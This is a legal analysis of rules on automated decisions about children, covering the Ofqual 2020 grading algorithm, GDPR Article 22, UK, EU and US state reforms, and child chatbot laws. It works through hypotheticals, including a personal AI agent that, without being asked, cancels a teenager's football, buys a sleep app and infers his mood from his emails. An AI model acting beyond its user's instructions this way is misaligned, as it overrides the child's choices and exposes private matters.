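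Suppose that 10 per cent of a school's recent mathematics pupils got an A, although their earlier results suggested that 20 per cent would. This year's class has 20 pupils, all with earlier results, and those results suggest that 30 per cent will get an A. The model gives the school 10 + (30 − 20) = 20 per cent, or four As, which go to the four pupils at the top of the teacher's ranking. If the teacher thought seven pupils deserved an A, the other three would get a lower grade, however good their work was. The full model then adjusted grade boundaries nationally.

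Past results are a poor guide to grades in very small classes, so the model relied partly or wholly on teachers' grades for those classes. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

When pupils received their results on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' estimates. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.3 per cent of all grades were two grades lower and 0.2 per cent were three grades lower. Only 2.2 per cent were higher. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model and gave each pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher.

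### Whether Article 22 covered the exam grades

The GDPR still applied in the UK that summer, and losing a university place is clearly a significant effect. The dispute was about the word "solely". Ofqual maintained that the model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in the process. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level pupil who prepared a legal challenge with the campaign group Foxglove, argued the opposite. The ICO reminded people of the strict limits on automated decisions and reported Ofqual's position, but didn't say publicly whether it agreed.

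Ofqual had a reasonable point about the rankings. They were human judgements about individual pupils, made by their teachers, and they strongly affected who got which grade. In the smallest classes, the teacher's grade became the result.

But in larger classes no person could change the outcome for an individual. A teacher who believed that a pupil deserved a B could rank her higher, at another pupil's expense, but couldn't stop the model from giving her a C. Exam board staff checked that the process had run correctly and did not reconsider each pupil's work. Pupils had no direct right to appeal on the ground that the grade misjudged their ability. Teachers supplied information to the formula but didn't decide what to do with its result. The grades in larger classes therefore look solely automated under the Working Party's test, which counts human involvement only if the person has the authority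 to change the decision.

If Article 22 applied, Ofqual's best defence would have been the exception for decisions authorised by law. UK law at the time required anyone relying on that exception to notify the people affected, who then had a month to request reconsideration or a new decision that wasn't solely automated. Exam boards could have faced requests about hundreds of thousands of grades within weeks of the university term. The government's reversal ended the dispute before a court could rule.

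The later SCHUFA ruling would help pupils in a similar case rebut an argument that universities, not exam boards, made the decisions that mattered. But it wouldn't settle whether human work before the calculation, such as the teachers' rankings, stops a decision from being solely automated.

Norway's data protection authority avoided this problem by relying mainly on the GDPR's general principles that personal data must be accurate and that organisations must use it fairly and transparently. The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma is taught in schools around the world, had also cancelled its exams and used a formula that combined pupils' coursework and predicted grades with data about their schools' past results. In August 2020 the authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. It reasoned that a grade is supposed to describe a pupil's own achievement,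 and that earlier pupils' results at her school aren't evidence of that. Later that month the organisation revised its method and raised some grades.

These principles apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision, so nobody had to establish how much the teachers had contributed. They are also more open to argument, because any prediction about a person draws on data about other people. The authority's objection is stronger against a grade, which certifies what a pupil has done, than against a warning that she may need help, which openly estimates what might happen.

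### The school agent's decision to move the girl

Suppose the 12-year-old's school is a state school in Ireland, where the GDPR applies. When the agent changes her timetable, no person takes part in the decision. The deputy head set the agent's goal, but he made no judgement about her. If setting a general goal counted as human involvement, almost no decision would be solely automated.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how much the move affects the pupil. Irish pupils take mathematics at higher or ordinary level in their first state exams, usually at about 15, and universities later give extra admission points for passing it at higher level. A move at 12 can affect both the level a pupil takes in those exams and whether they later earn the extra points.

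| What the move involves | Is it significant enough for Article 22? |
|---|---|
| Two weeks of extra practice, then a return to her old group | Probably not |
| A slower group until the summer, with the same syllabus | Arguable, and more likely if pupils rarely move back |
| A group that prepares only for the ordinary-level exam | Probably |
| Removal from the mathematics course | Almost certainly |

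Article 22 is about a decision's effect on the child, which doesn't become smaller because teachers regroup pupils all the time and nobody treats this as a legal event. In the Austrian case, courts required an explanation of an assessment that had led a phone company to refuse a customer a €10 contract. The CJEU wasn't asked whether that refusal was serious enough, so the case is weak evidence of a low threshold, but it does make it harder to dismiss a year in the wrong class as trivial.

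If the move is significant, none of the exceptions fits well. The girl has no contract with a state school, and automation isn't necessary because a teacher could easily decide on her group. A general legal power to organise classes doesn't authorise automated decisions or provide the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The school could ask her parents for explicit consent, but the Swedish case shows that a regulator could easily reject it. Recital 71 counts against the school under each exception because she is a child. If the register marks her three absences as medical appointments, the agent may also have based its decision on health data, which is subject to the stricter conditions.

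Offering her parents an appeal on Monday wouldn't solve this, because a right to human review is a condition of using an exception and doesn't make a prohibited decision lawful. The school needs a person to decide before the timetable changes. If the agent proposed 15 moves in a night and the deputy head spent ten minutes on each, he would need two and a half hours. Ten minutes would be enough to look up the reason for each absence and speak to the teacher, who would tell him about the orthodontist.

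He would also have to be free to leave her where she is. That is harder if the agent has already written to her parents or booked the counsellor, because if he refused the move he would have to explain a prediction the family has read. Each of these acts may be too minor on its own to fall under Article 22, and how the law treats a chain of small actions is a separate problem. The simplest precaution is for the agent to save the email as a draft and wait to book the counsellor until he has decided.

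Her parents may also be able to object to the profiling itself. State schools in Europe usually justify their use of pupils' data as necessary for a public task, and Article 21 lets a person object to profiling justified this way for reasons connected with their own situation. If they object, the school must stop profiling the girl unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. This right applies even if the move is minor or the deputy head makes the decision himself. The school must tell families about the right clearly and separately from other information, so it should do this in September, when he switches the agent on.

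## Later versions of the rule in the UK, the EU and US states

If the move to another group were significant, the Irish school would need a teacher to approve it beforehand. A state school in England might not need that approval, because the UK loosened its rule in February 2026. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but negotiations have slowed. In the United States, several states have rules on automated decisions, though most apply to businesses and not to public schools.

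### From a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the old article, an organisation needed an exception before it could let software make a significant decision alone. For decisions that don't involve sensitive data, it now needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data and a set of safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, counts the change among the most important departures from EU data protection law since Brexit.

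Article 22A keeps the old threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. If a deputy head sees only a forecast that a pupil has a 70 per cent chance of failing, and approves the move on that basis, the heavy reliance on profiling weighs against finding that the deputy head's involvement was meaningful.

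Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decisions it has made about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can do all of this after the decision has taken effect. Breaches fall into the UK GDPR's higher band of fines.

Article 22D lets a government minister, with Parliament's approval, specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or which decisions have a similarly significant effect. For example, a regulation could settle whether moving a pupil to a slower mathematics group is significant. The minister can also add safeguards, but can't amend the four in Article 22C. Critics of the bill objected that these powers let ministers redefine the rule's central concepts.

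The new approach is easier for organisations to apply and allows more useful automation. For example, a council that wants to approve benefits overnight no longer has to find an exception that fits. But three of the four safeguards help only if someone uses them, whereas the old prohibition protected children even if nobody objected.

### When the decision uses health data

Article 22B keeps something close to the old prohibition for decisions based even partly on special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnicity. Software may make such a decision alone in two situations. The first is when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, including data that isn't sensitive. The second is when there is a substantial public interest in using the sensitive data and the decision is either necessary for a contract with that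 person or required or authorised by law.

This matters for the school agent because English schools use a separate attendance code, M, for medical and dental appointments. If the agent takes that code into account for the girl's three missed Mondays, it has probably used health data. The school would then need to meet one of the two conditions, and would struggle to. If the agent counts the Mondays simply as absences, it may avoid the stricter rule, but it will mistake visits to the orthodontist for truancy. The law therefore makes the better-informed decision harder to automate. A school could avoid the problem by having a teacher check the reasons for absence and make the decision.

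Article 22B also bars significant decisions made solely by automated means if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, including safeguarding children. A tutoring company could use this basis to share a concern about a pupil's safety, but not to let software alone make a significant decision about her.

### The ICO's guidance on decisions about children

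Articles 22A to 22D don't mention children, as the ICO's guidance notes. *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions* accepts that organisations can make automated decisions about children, but says they "should" avoid doing so "wherever possible". This is at least as strong as the ICO's earlier advice that such decisions should not be the norm. It is still advice, because the ICO normally uses "should" for what it expects and "must" for what the law requires.

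The ICO considers profiling and automated decisions about children likely to create a high risk, so an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment like the one the Children's Code requires. An English school would therefore have to assess the agent's risks before the deputy head switched it on in September, even if he planned to approve every move himself.

The safeguards also have to suit the child, and the organisation should be able to show how it took children's needs into account. For a 12-year-old, suitable safeguards might include a short explanation in plain language and a named teacher she can talk to, which would be much more useful to her than a link to a complaints form.

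The ICO's example of a decision with a legal effect is a local authority using software to determine which children qualify for free school meals. The decision affects a legal entitlement, so it is significant whether or not the child qualifies. The Act's parallel rules for law enforcement, however, cover only adverse effects.

In another example, a video-sharing service uses software to analyse a 16-year-old's video together with the user's personal information. The software classifies the video as breaking the service's policies and removes it. This is a significant decision because the teenager relies on videos for income. If a classmate lost a similar video that earned nothing, the decision might not count as significant, although it could if the video were part of a college application. A service that removes millions of videos can't easily know which ones matter this much to their makers,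 so the simplest solution is to offer everyone a human review. Even then, the 16-year-old could lose several days' income while waiting.

The ICO is still developing its guidance on how to apply the law on automated decisions, which has already changed. On 31 March 2026, it opened a consultation on its general guidance about the new articles. In a letter to ministers in late May, it listed a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on agentic AI among its work for the next 12 months (ICO, 2026).

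### What the Digital Omnibus would change in Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws published on 19 November 2025, would change Article 22 in two main ways. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated significant decisions, with three exceptions. The amended article would instead state that organisations may make these decisions only if one of those exceptions applies. It would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

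The first change is smaller than it seems, because a rule that allows something only under three conditions still forbids it otherwise. But it would remove the wording that gives people a right, which could affect how courts interpret doubtful cases. The European digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The second change would have more practical effect. Suppose a 17-year-old signs up with an online exam-preparation company, and its software refuses him a place on the advanced course. Under regulators' current interpretation, the company can't easily call automation necessary if a tutor could have assessed him just as well. Under the Commission's version, having a tutor available wouldn't count against the company. He could still ask for a person to review the decision, but only after the software had refused him.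 In another paper, EDRi (2026) argued that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

Supporters of the clarification reply that the present test makes the contract exception almost useless, since a person could make nearly any decision given enough time. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls it the Commission's most useful change to the article. The supporters' argument is fair for an online loan of a few hundred euros, where a human decision might cost more than the lender earns, but it is weaker for decisions about pupils, because schools already employ people who know them.

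The proposal would barely affect the school agent, because the exception requires a contract with the person the decision is about. A state school has no contract with the girl, and a private school's contract is usually with her parents. The exception is more likely to apply to the personal agent, since the boy has accepted its maker's terms, although in many countries a 15-year-old can make only limited contracts.

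### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The Omnibus needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a Council text that had dropped the restructuring of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). By May, according to Barczentewicz, the Council had restored the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the clarification about contracts from the article into a non-binding recital, but had kept other parts of the Commission's rewrite.

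The recital appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft dated 22 June. It explains that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could make it, but should use the least intrusive automated method if several work equally well. The organisation would therefore compare software with other software, and no longer with a teacher. The recital doesn't mention children.

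The May text would also have the European Data Protection Board specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz objects that this hands power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. Children would probably get more protection than the Commission intended, because the guidelines the Board has adopted already advise organisations not to rely on the exceptions for decisions about children.

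The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had settled its negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions can't begin until Parliament has its own position.

The European Parliament's two lead committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Lawmakers presented the joint draft on 13 July and left negotiations on amendments until after the summer (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026).

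Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments, classes 248 from the centre-right European People's Party as reducing privacy and 24 as strengthening it. For the Socialists and Democrats, the figures are 25 and 37. The scores are the website's own judgement, but they suggest how far apart the two groups are. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement.

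In December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of disagreements within the European People's Party. EU leaders had asked in March for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unachievable. The original Article 22 continues to apply until the institutions agree.

### California's rules on automated decisions

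California's privacy agency has written the most detailed American rules on this subject. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To keep a decision outside the rules, a business needs a person who can interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This requirement is close to the European test of meaningful involvement.

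A business must notify people before it uses the software for a significant decision, and must explain on request how the software reached a decision. It must usually let people opt out, but it can refuse if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse for admissions decisions if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do on a course, and the software works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

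The rules' list of significant decisions includes education, but only admission to academic or vocational programmes, credentials such as diplomas, and suspension and expulsion. A move between mathematics groups doesn't fit any of these. The rules also apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size or with a large trade in personal data, so they exclude public schools.

A large for-profit school in California would still have to carry out a risk assessment before using software to infer a student's ability, health or behaviour from systematic observation, even if no significant decision followed. Using the agent to forecast that the girl will fail would probably trigger this duty, although moving her to another group wouldn't give her a right to opt out.

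California's privacy law bars a business from selling the data of a child it knows to be under 16 without consent. A parent must consent for a child under 13, while children aged 13 to 15 consent for themselves. The state's rules on automated decisions do not divide children by age in this way. A parent would normally opt out for a young child, but it is less clear whether a parent could opt out for a 15-year-old who does not want to.

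### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and regularly assess those systems' impact. Businesses complained about the cost, and the legislature postponed the law before it took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, due to apply from 1 January 2027.

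The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. An organisation must give notice when it uses covered software. After an adverse decision, it must explain the software's role, let the person correct wrong data and offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The law covers enrolment and opportunities in education, as well as areas such as jobs, housing and health care.

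It is arguable whether a place in a mathematics group counts as an educational opportunity. The argument is stronger for a place on the only course that leads to advanced mathematics than for a place in one of two groups with the same syllabus. The law is aimed at those who do business in the state, so it applies more clearly to a private school or software company than to a public school district. It has no separate rights for children, so a parent would have to act for a 12-year-old under the ordinary rules on guardianship.

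### Who can opt out for a child

About 20 states have general privacy laws, and most let people opt out of profiling used for significant decisions. Virginia's law, a model for many of the others, includes decisions about education enrolment. But it exempts public bodies, non-profits and records that FERPA covers, so it applies to few decisions by schools.

Under Virginia's law, a parent or guardian can opt out on behalf of a child under 13, but from 13 the teenager has to do it. Only the 15-year-old himself could therefore tell a tutoring company to stop profiling him, and he is less likely than his parents to read its privacy notice, though he may understand its software better. Under FERPA, however, his parents could inspect the predictions in his school file.

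An opt-out is of little use after the decision, so the family needs to know about the profiling beforehand. Colorado's privacy law avoids this problem for many online services by requiring consent instead. Since October 2025, a service that knows a user is under 18, or wilfully disregards the fact, has needed consent before profiling the user for a significant decision. A parent gives consent for a child under 13, and older children give their own.

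Minnesota's law is more useful after a decision. It lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and find out what they could have done to get a different one. If the decision relied on wrong data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. A family could use this right against a private tutoring company that had counted medical appointments as truancy. FERPA gives no right to have a forecast reconsidered, and Minnesota's law doesn't cover public schools.

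### The girl's move under each version

The table assumes that the girl attends a state or public school and that the agent moves her without a teacher's approval.

| Version | Does it cover the move? | What the school must do | Who acts for the girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 today | If the effect is significant | Have a teacher decide first, since no exception fits well | Nobody needs to, because the ban applies automatically |
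| EU, Council draft of June 2026 | If the effect is significant | Much the same, because she has no contract with the school | Nobody needs to |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | If the effect is significant | Tell her, hear her side and offer a human review; meet stricter conditions if the agent used health data | She or her parents must ask for the review |
| California's rules | No | Nothing under these rules | No one |
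| Colorado's law from 2027 | Doubtful | If covered, give notice, explain an adverse decision, correct wrong data and offer a review where reasonable | Probably her parents |
| Virginia's opt-out | No | Nothing under this law | No one, although her parents could opt out of profiling by a covered company |

In England, the agent could therefore move her on Sunday night and the school could offer a review on Monday, provided the school had done its impact assessment and the agent had not used health data. The school would still have to show that it had used her data fairly and accurately, which would be difficult if it had treated three orthodontist's appointments as a sign of failure. It would also have to explain why it ignored the ICO's advice even though a teacher could have checked the file in ten minutes.

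If a teacher made a genuine decision first, the European and UK rules on solely automated decisions would no longer apply. Colorado's law could still apply, because it covers software that materially influences a decision even when a person makes the final choice. If that law covered the school, parents would still have a right to an explanation when the teacher relied heavily on the agent's forecast.

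## Rules on what an AI product may do with a child

The rules on automated decisions apply to the school agent only if its decision is serious enough, and they give a 15-year-old little protection from his own assistant. Some newer laws regulate how an AI product behaves towards a child, including what it may remember and when it may speak first. California and New York enacted laws of this kind in September and October 2026, Congress is considering a bill, and the EU's AI Act covers a few practices that affect children. The American lawmakers were responding to several teenagers' suicides and thinking mainly of chatbots, so their rules cover conversations much better than the actions an agent takes.

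### Who is covered by the Youth AI Privacy Act

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, S. 4199, in March 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August, after adopting a rewritten text from Markey and four further amendments, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The bill still needed votes in the full Senate and the House, and will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

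In Markey's rewritten text, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* closes a gap in COPPA by counting "derived data", which covers inferences and predictions, as personal data. The maker of the personal agent therefore couldn't avoid the bill by arguing that it had inferred the boy's mood rather than collected that information from him.

The bill defines an AI chatbot as a natural language interface that gives adaptive responses to a user's inputs, "simulating interpersonal interaction with a user". The personal agent probably qualifies if the boy types ordinary sentences and it answers the way a person would. The definition requires only a simulated interaction, and the bill's findings are about AI chatbots in general, which about two-thirds of teenagers use. Both points weaken the objection its maker could raise, that a calendar tool doesn't pretend to be anyone's friend.

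The maker would have a better argument that the bill doesn't apply if the boy set up the agent through a form and it then worked in the background. That agent could read the same emails and buy the same sleep app, but it would probably fall outside the bill because there would be no conversation.

The school agent falls outside the bill, which protects minors who use a chatbot. The agent's user is the deputy head, and the girl never types anything into it.

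Under the bill, a company's duties begin when it knows that a user is under 18 or when the circumstances fairly imply it. The bill doesn't require companies to check ages or collect age information they don't already collect. The Senate's COPPA 2.0 uses the same knowledge test.

### The ban on profiling and the limit on memory

Under the bill, a company that knows a user is a minor may not use his personal data to profile him. This is stricter than the UK's Children's Code, because neither the boy nor his parents can switch profiling on. But the bill defines profiling more narrowly than European law does, as processing data for the purpose of detecting and classifying "personality and behavioral characteristics". A label such as "impulsive buyer" fits that definition. "In a low mood" is less certain to fit, because a mood may be a passing state and the definition doesn't mention health. The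 company could also claim that it read his messages to plan his week and not to classify him, though that would be hard to defend if the agent saved the label.

A chatbot may use a minor's personal data to produce or personalise its answers only if the data is in the model's context window (the text it can process at one time) and the company collected it during the current session. A session ends 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever comes first. Messages from the chatbot don't extend it. For example, if a minor first writes at 8 a.m. on Monday and sends the last message at 9 p.m. that day, the session ends at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the minor keeps writing every few hours, it ends at 8 a.m. on Thursday.

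Under the rewritten text, a parent could allow longer sessions, up to 30 days, by giving the kind of verifiable consent COPPA requires. The consent requirement applies to every minor, so a 17-year-old couldn't make the choice himself. The committee may have changed the 30-day limit. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, argued during debate on an amendment that parents should be able to choose a longer period. The committee adopted an amendment from Cruz that day.

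The limit would stop a conclusion the personal agent saved in October from affecting its advice in March, but would do less to restrict the data behind that conclusion. The bill defines collecting as obtaining data "by any means", so an agent that reopens the boy's inbox in a new session has arguably collected the emails during that session. It could then reread the October food orders and reach the same view of his sleep. To prevent this, the bill would have to limit how far back an agent may look in a connected account.

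### Whether the bill would stop the agent from acting unprompted

The bill also bars companies from giving a minor a chatbot that generates "an output absent a user-initiated input". It defines an output as information that the chatbot provides to a user. The personal agent cancelled football and bought an app without being asked to do either, but a message to the coach isn't an output, because the coach isn't a user. The purchase isn't one either, because it isn't information provided to the boy.

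The ban would apply if the agent told the boy what it had done or asked him beforehand, because a message such as "You seem tired, shall I cancel Saturday?" is an output that no input prompted. The bill separately bans notifications and push alerts, apart from reminders that the user is talking to an AI. An agent that acts in the background would therefore have to wait until the boy next opened the chat to ask for approval. This rule is sensible for a companion chatbot that sends "I miss you" at midnight, but for an agent it discourages the confirmation step that would protect the boy best.

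The maker might argue that "manage my week" was a user-initiated input that covers everything the agent does afterwards. The session rules count against this because they distinguish a user's own messages from activity that a chatbot initiates. The ban would also have little effect if one instruction could authorise weeks of messages.

Another clause in the bill might restrict the agent's actions by accident. It lets a company use what a minor provides to a chatbot only to produce outputs for that minor, or to identify and address risks of harm. Read literally, this would stop the agent from obeying "tell the coach I'm ill", because an email to the coach is not an output for the boy. The clause applies less clearly to emails from other people that the agent found in his inbox. The bill could therefore forbid an action the boy requested and permit one the agent initiated. A regulator would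 probably avoid this by treating the email as part of answering his request, but the wording shows that the drafters had conversations in mind.

The bill has no general rule on purchases either. It bans advertising to minors, along with recommendations influenced by a financial link between the company and the seller. If the sleep app's maker paid the agent's maker a commission, the agent couldn't recommend the app on that basis. The ban on recommendations wouldn't apply if the agent bought the app without recommending it.

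The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. Markey's text also let parents sue, but the committee removed that right, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a statement from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. States could keep laws that are at least as protective.

### California's Adam's Law

California's law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The two houses of the legislature passed it by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027.

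The new law covers companion chatbots, which an earlier state law defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists exclusions including standalone voice-activated devices and chatbots for customer service, internal productivity and video game characters. The new law also exempts chatbots that universities provide only for education and employers provide only for work, but it doesn't exempt schools in the same way.

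The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of the purpose its maker markets it for. A personal agent that remembers the boy and talks warmly with him may qualify, while one that only returns a list of completed tasks probably wouldn't.

According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a covered chatbot must turn memory and push notifications off by default for a child and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A child aged 16 or over can return to stored conversations as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

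The definition of memory became narrower as the bill advanced. The June version covered "information or analysis" from earlier conversations, interactions and logs, while the final version covers only the use of earlier conversations in later ones. An inference from the boy's food orders may therefore not count as memory, because he never discussed them with the agent.

Three other provisions come closer to what an agent does:

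- A company may use or share a child's information only as far as the service he requested needs it, apart from safety and legal purposes. Telling the coach that the boy will be absent might meet this test, but telling the coach that he is depressed almost certainly wouldn't.
- A company must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's health, unless it is a regulated medical device. Inferring a sleep problem and buying an app for it comes close to both.
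- A chatbot may not ask a child to spend money to maintain their relationship. This wouldn't cover the sleep app, because the agent didn't ask him for anything.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risk of harm to children, including financial harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. A company that lets children's agents buy things would therefore have to consider mistaken purchases, although the law has no specific rule on them.

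Independent audits of existing chatbots begin by 1 January 2029 and then take place every two years. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, the state attorney general receives a summary, and the public gets a shorter one. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over some violations, but a purely financial loss must exceed $1,000, which is far more than a month's subscription to a sleep app.

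Makers that admit only adults can avoid most of these duties, but they must still determine users' ages, normally from an age signal that the phone's operating system or app store supplies. If the boy's phone identifies him as 15, he will probably lose access to the agent altogether.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's law starts sooner, on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes the boy's personal agent. Chatbots used solely for customer service, or solely for research, efficiency or technical help, are exempt if they can't respond on other topics. An agent built on a general language model can discuss almost anything, so its maker would struggle to use this exemption. Systems for a business's internal purposes are also exempt,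 which might be relevant to the school agent, although the girl isn't its user anyway.

The law lists 12 features that a company may not provide to minors. They include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, encourage self-harm or secrecy, flatter the user or contain sexually explicit material. Two of the prohibitions are especially relevant to the boy's agent. It may not raise questions about his emotions that go beyond a direct response to what he asked. It also may not use information about his health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired from him more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A parent can't extend that period.

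Unlike the federal bill, this limit on memory applies to more than outputs, so it could cover a purchase or an email. But each feature counts only if it operates during an interaction between the chatbot and the user. If the agent cancels football while the boy is asleep, its maker could argue that there was no interaction. The maker could also argue that it acquired the food orders from a delivery company. The law clearly forbids the agent from asking about his mood unprompted, but it is much less clear whether it forbids the agent from acting on his mood without saying anything.

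The New York law requires no audits, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

| | Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey's text) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that simulate interpersonal interaction | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Most conversational generative AI |
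| Memory | Current session only; a parent can allow up to 30 days | Off unless a parent turns it on | Personal matters for up to 12 hours in the same session |
| Purchases by an agent | No specific rule | No specific rule, but the risk assessment includes financial harm | No specific rule |
| Messages to other people | No specific rule, though the limit on input data may apply | Only information that the requested service needs | No specific rule |
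| Independent audits | None | Every two years, from 2029 | None |
| Main start date | Not yet law | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws regulates tool use as such.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems generally, whether or not they converse. Article 5 bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if its aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

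The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture. The personal agent's single purchase would be hard to fit into the ban, because a month's subscription is a small loss and the agent acted in the boy's place without changing how he behaved. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the agent had learned to offer him paid games whenever he was lonely, until he had spent his savings.

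Article 5 also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A school therefore can't use cameras to measure whether a student looks bored, but the ban wouldn't stop an AI agent from guessing the student's mood from late-night logins.

The Act's high-risk category is more important for the school agent. In education, it covers AI intended for these uses:

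- deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or can access
- detecting cheating in tests

Moving the girl because of her falling marks probably fits the second use, and placing her in a group that prepares only for Ireland's ordinary-level exam would fit the third. A company can sometimes keep its system out of the category by showing that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but that exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as the school agent does.

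The AI Act covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. The agent is high-risk even if the deputy head reads the file and makes the decision himself. Most of the duties apply without the school having to establish that the move significantly affects the girl.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks and consider whether it could harm people under 18. It must use suitable training data, test the system's accuracy, and build in logs and a way for a person to override or stop the system. The school must have trained staff oversee the system with the authority to intervene, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell pupils that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. A state school must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. If the decision significantly affects the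 girl, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A deputy head could bring these duties on a school without realising it, by connecting an ordinary office assistant to the gradebook and telling it to place pupils in groups. The school might then have to produce technical documentation for a product it knows little about.

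These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will not yet apply at the time of the girl's move this November, but the GDPR and the bans in Article 5 already do.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Critics of the American laws disagree about age checks. Daly (2026), writing for the EFF in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, argues that special rules for minors would lead companies to collect more data to identify them. Others fear that without mandatory checks, companies would simply claim not to know who is a child. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that supports Markey's bill, replied that courts had struck down similar laws over mandatory age checks, according to Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox*. The bill uses an implied-knowledge test to deal with companies that feign ignorance. New York instead requires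 a company to use a method stronger than an adult's own statement of age before it offers any of the 12 features. California lets companies avoid determining ages if they give everyone the main protections for children.

The free speech objection is strongest against New York's law, which forbids outputs framed as a chatbot's personal opinions. An AI tutor that says "I think your second draft is better" arguably offers one. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A court blocked parts of California's design code because of a similar vagueness problem.

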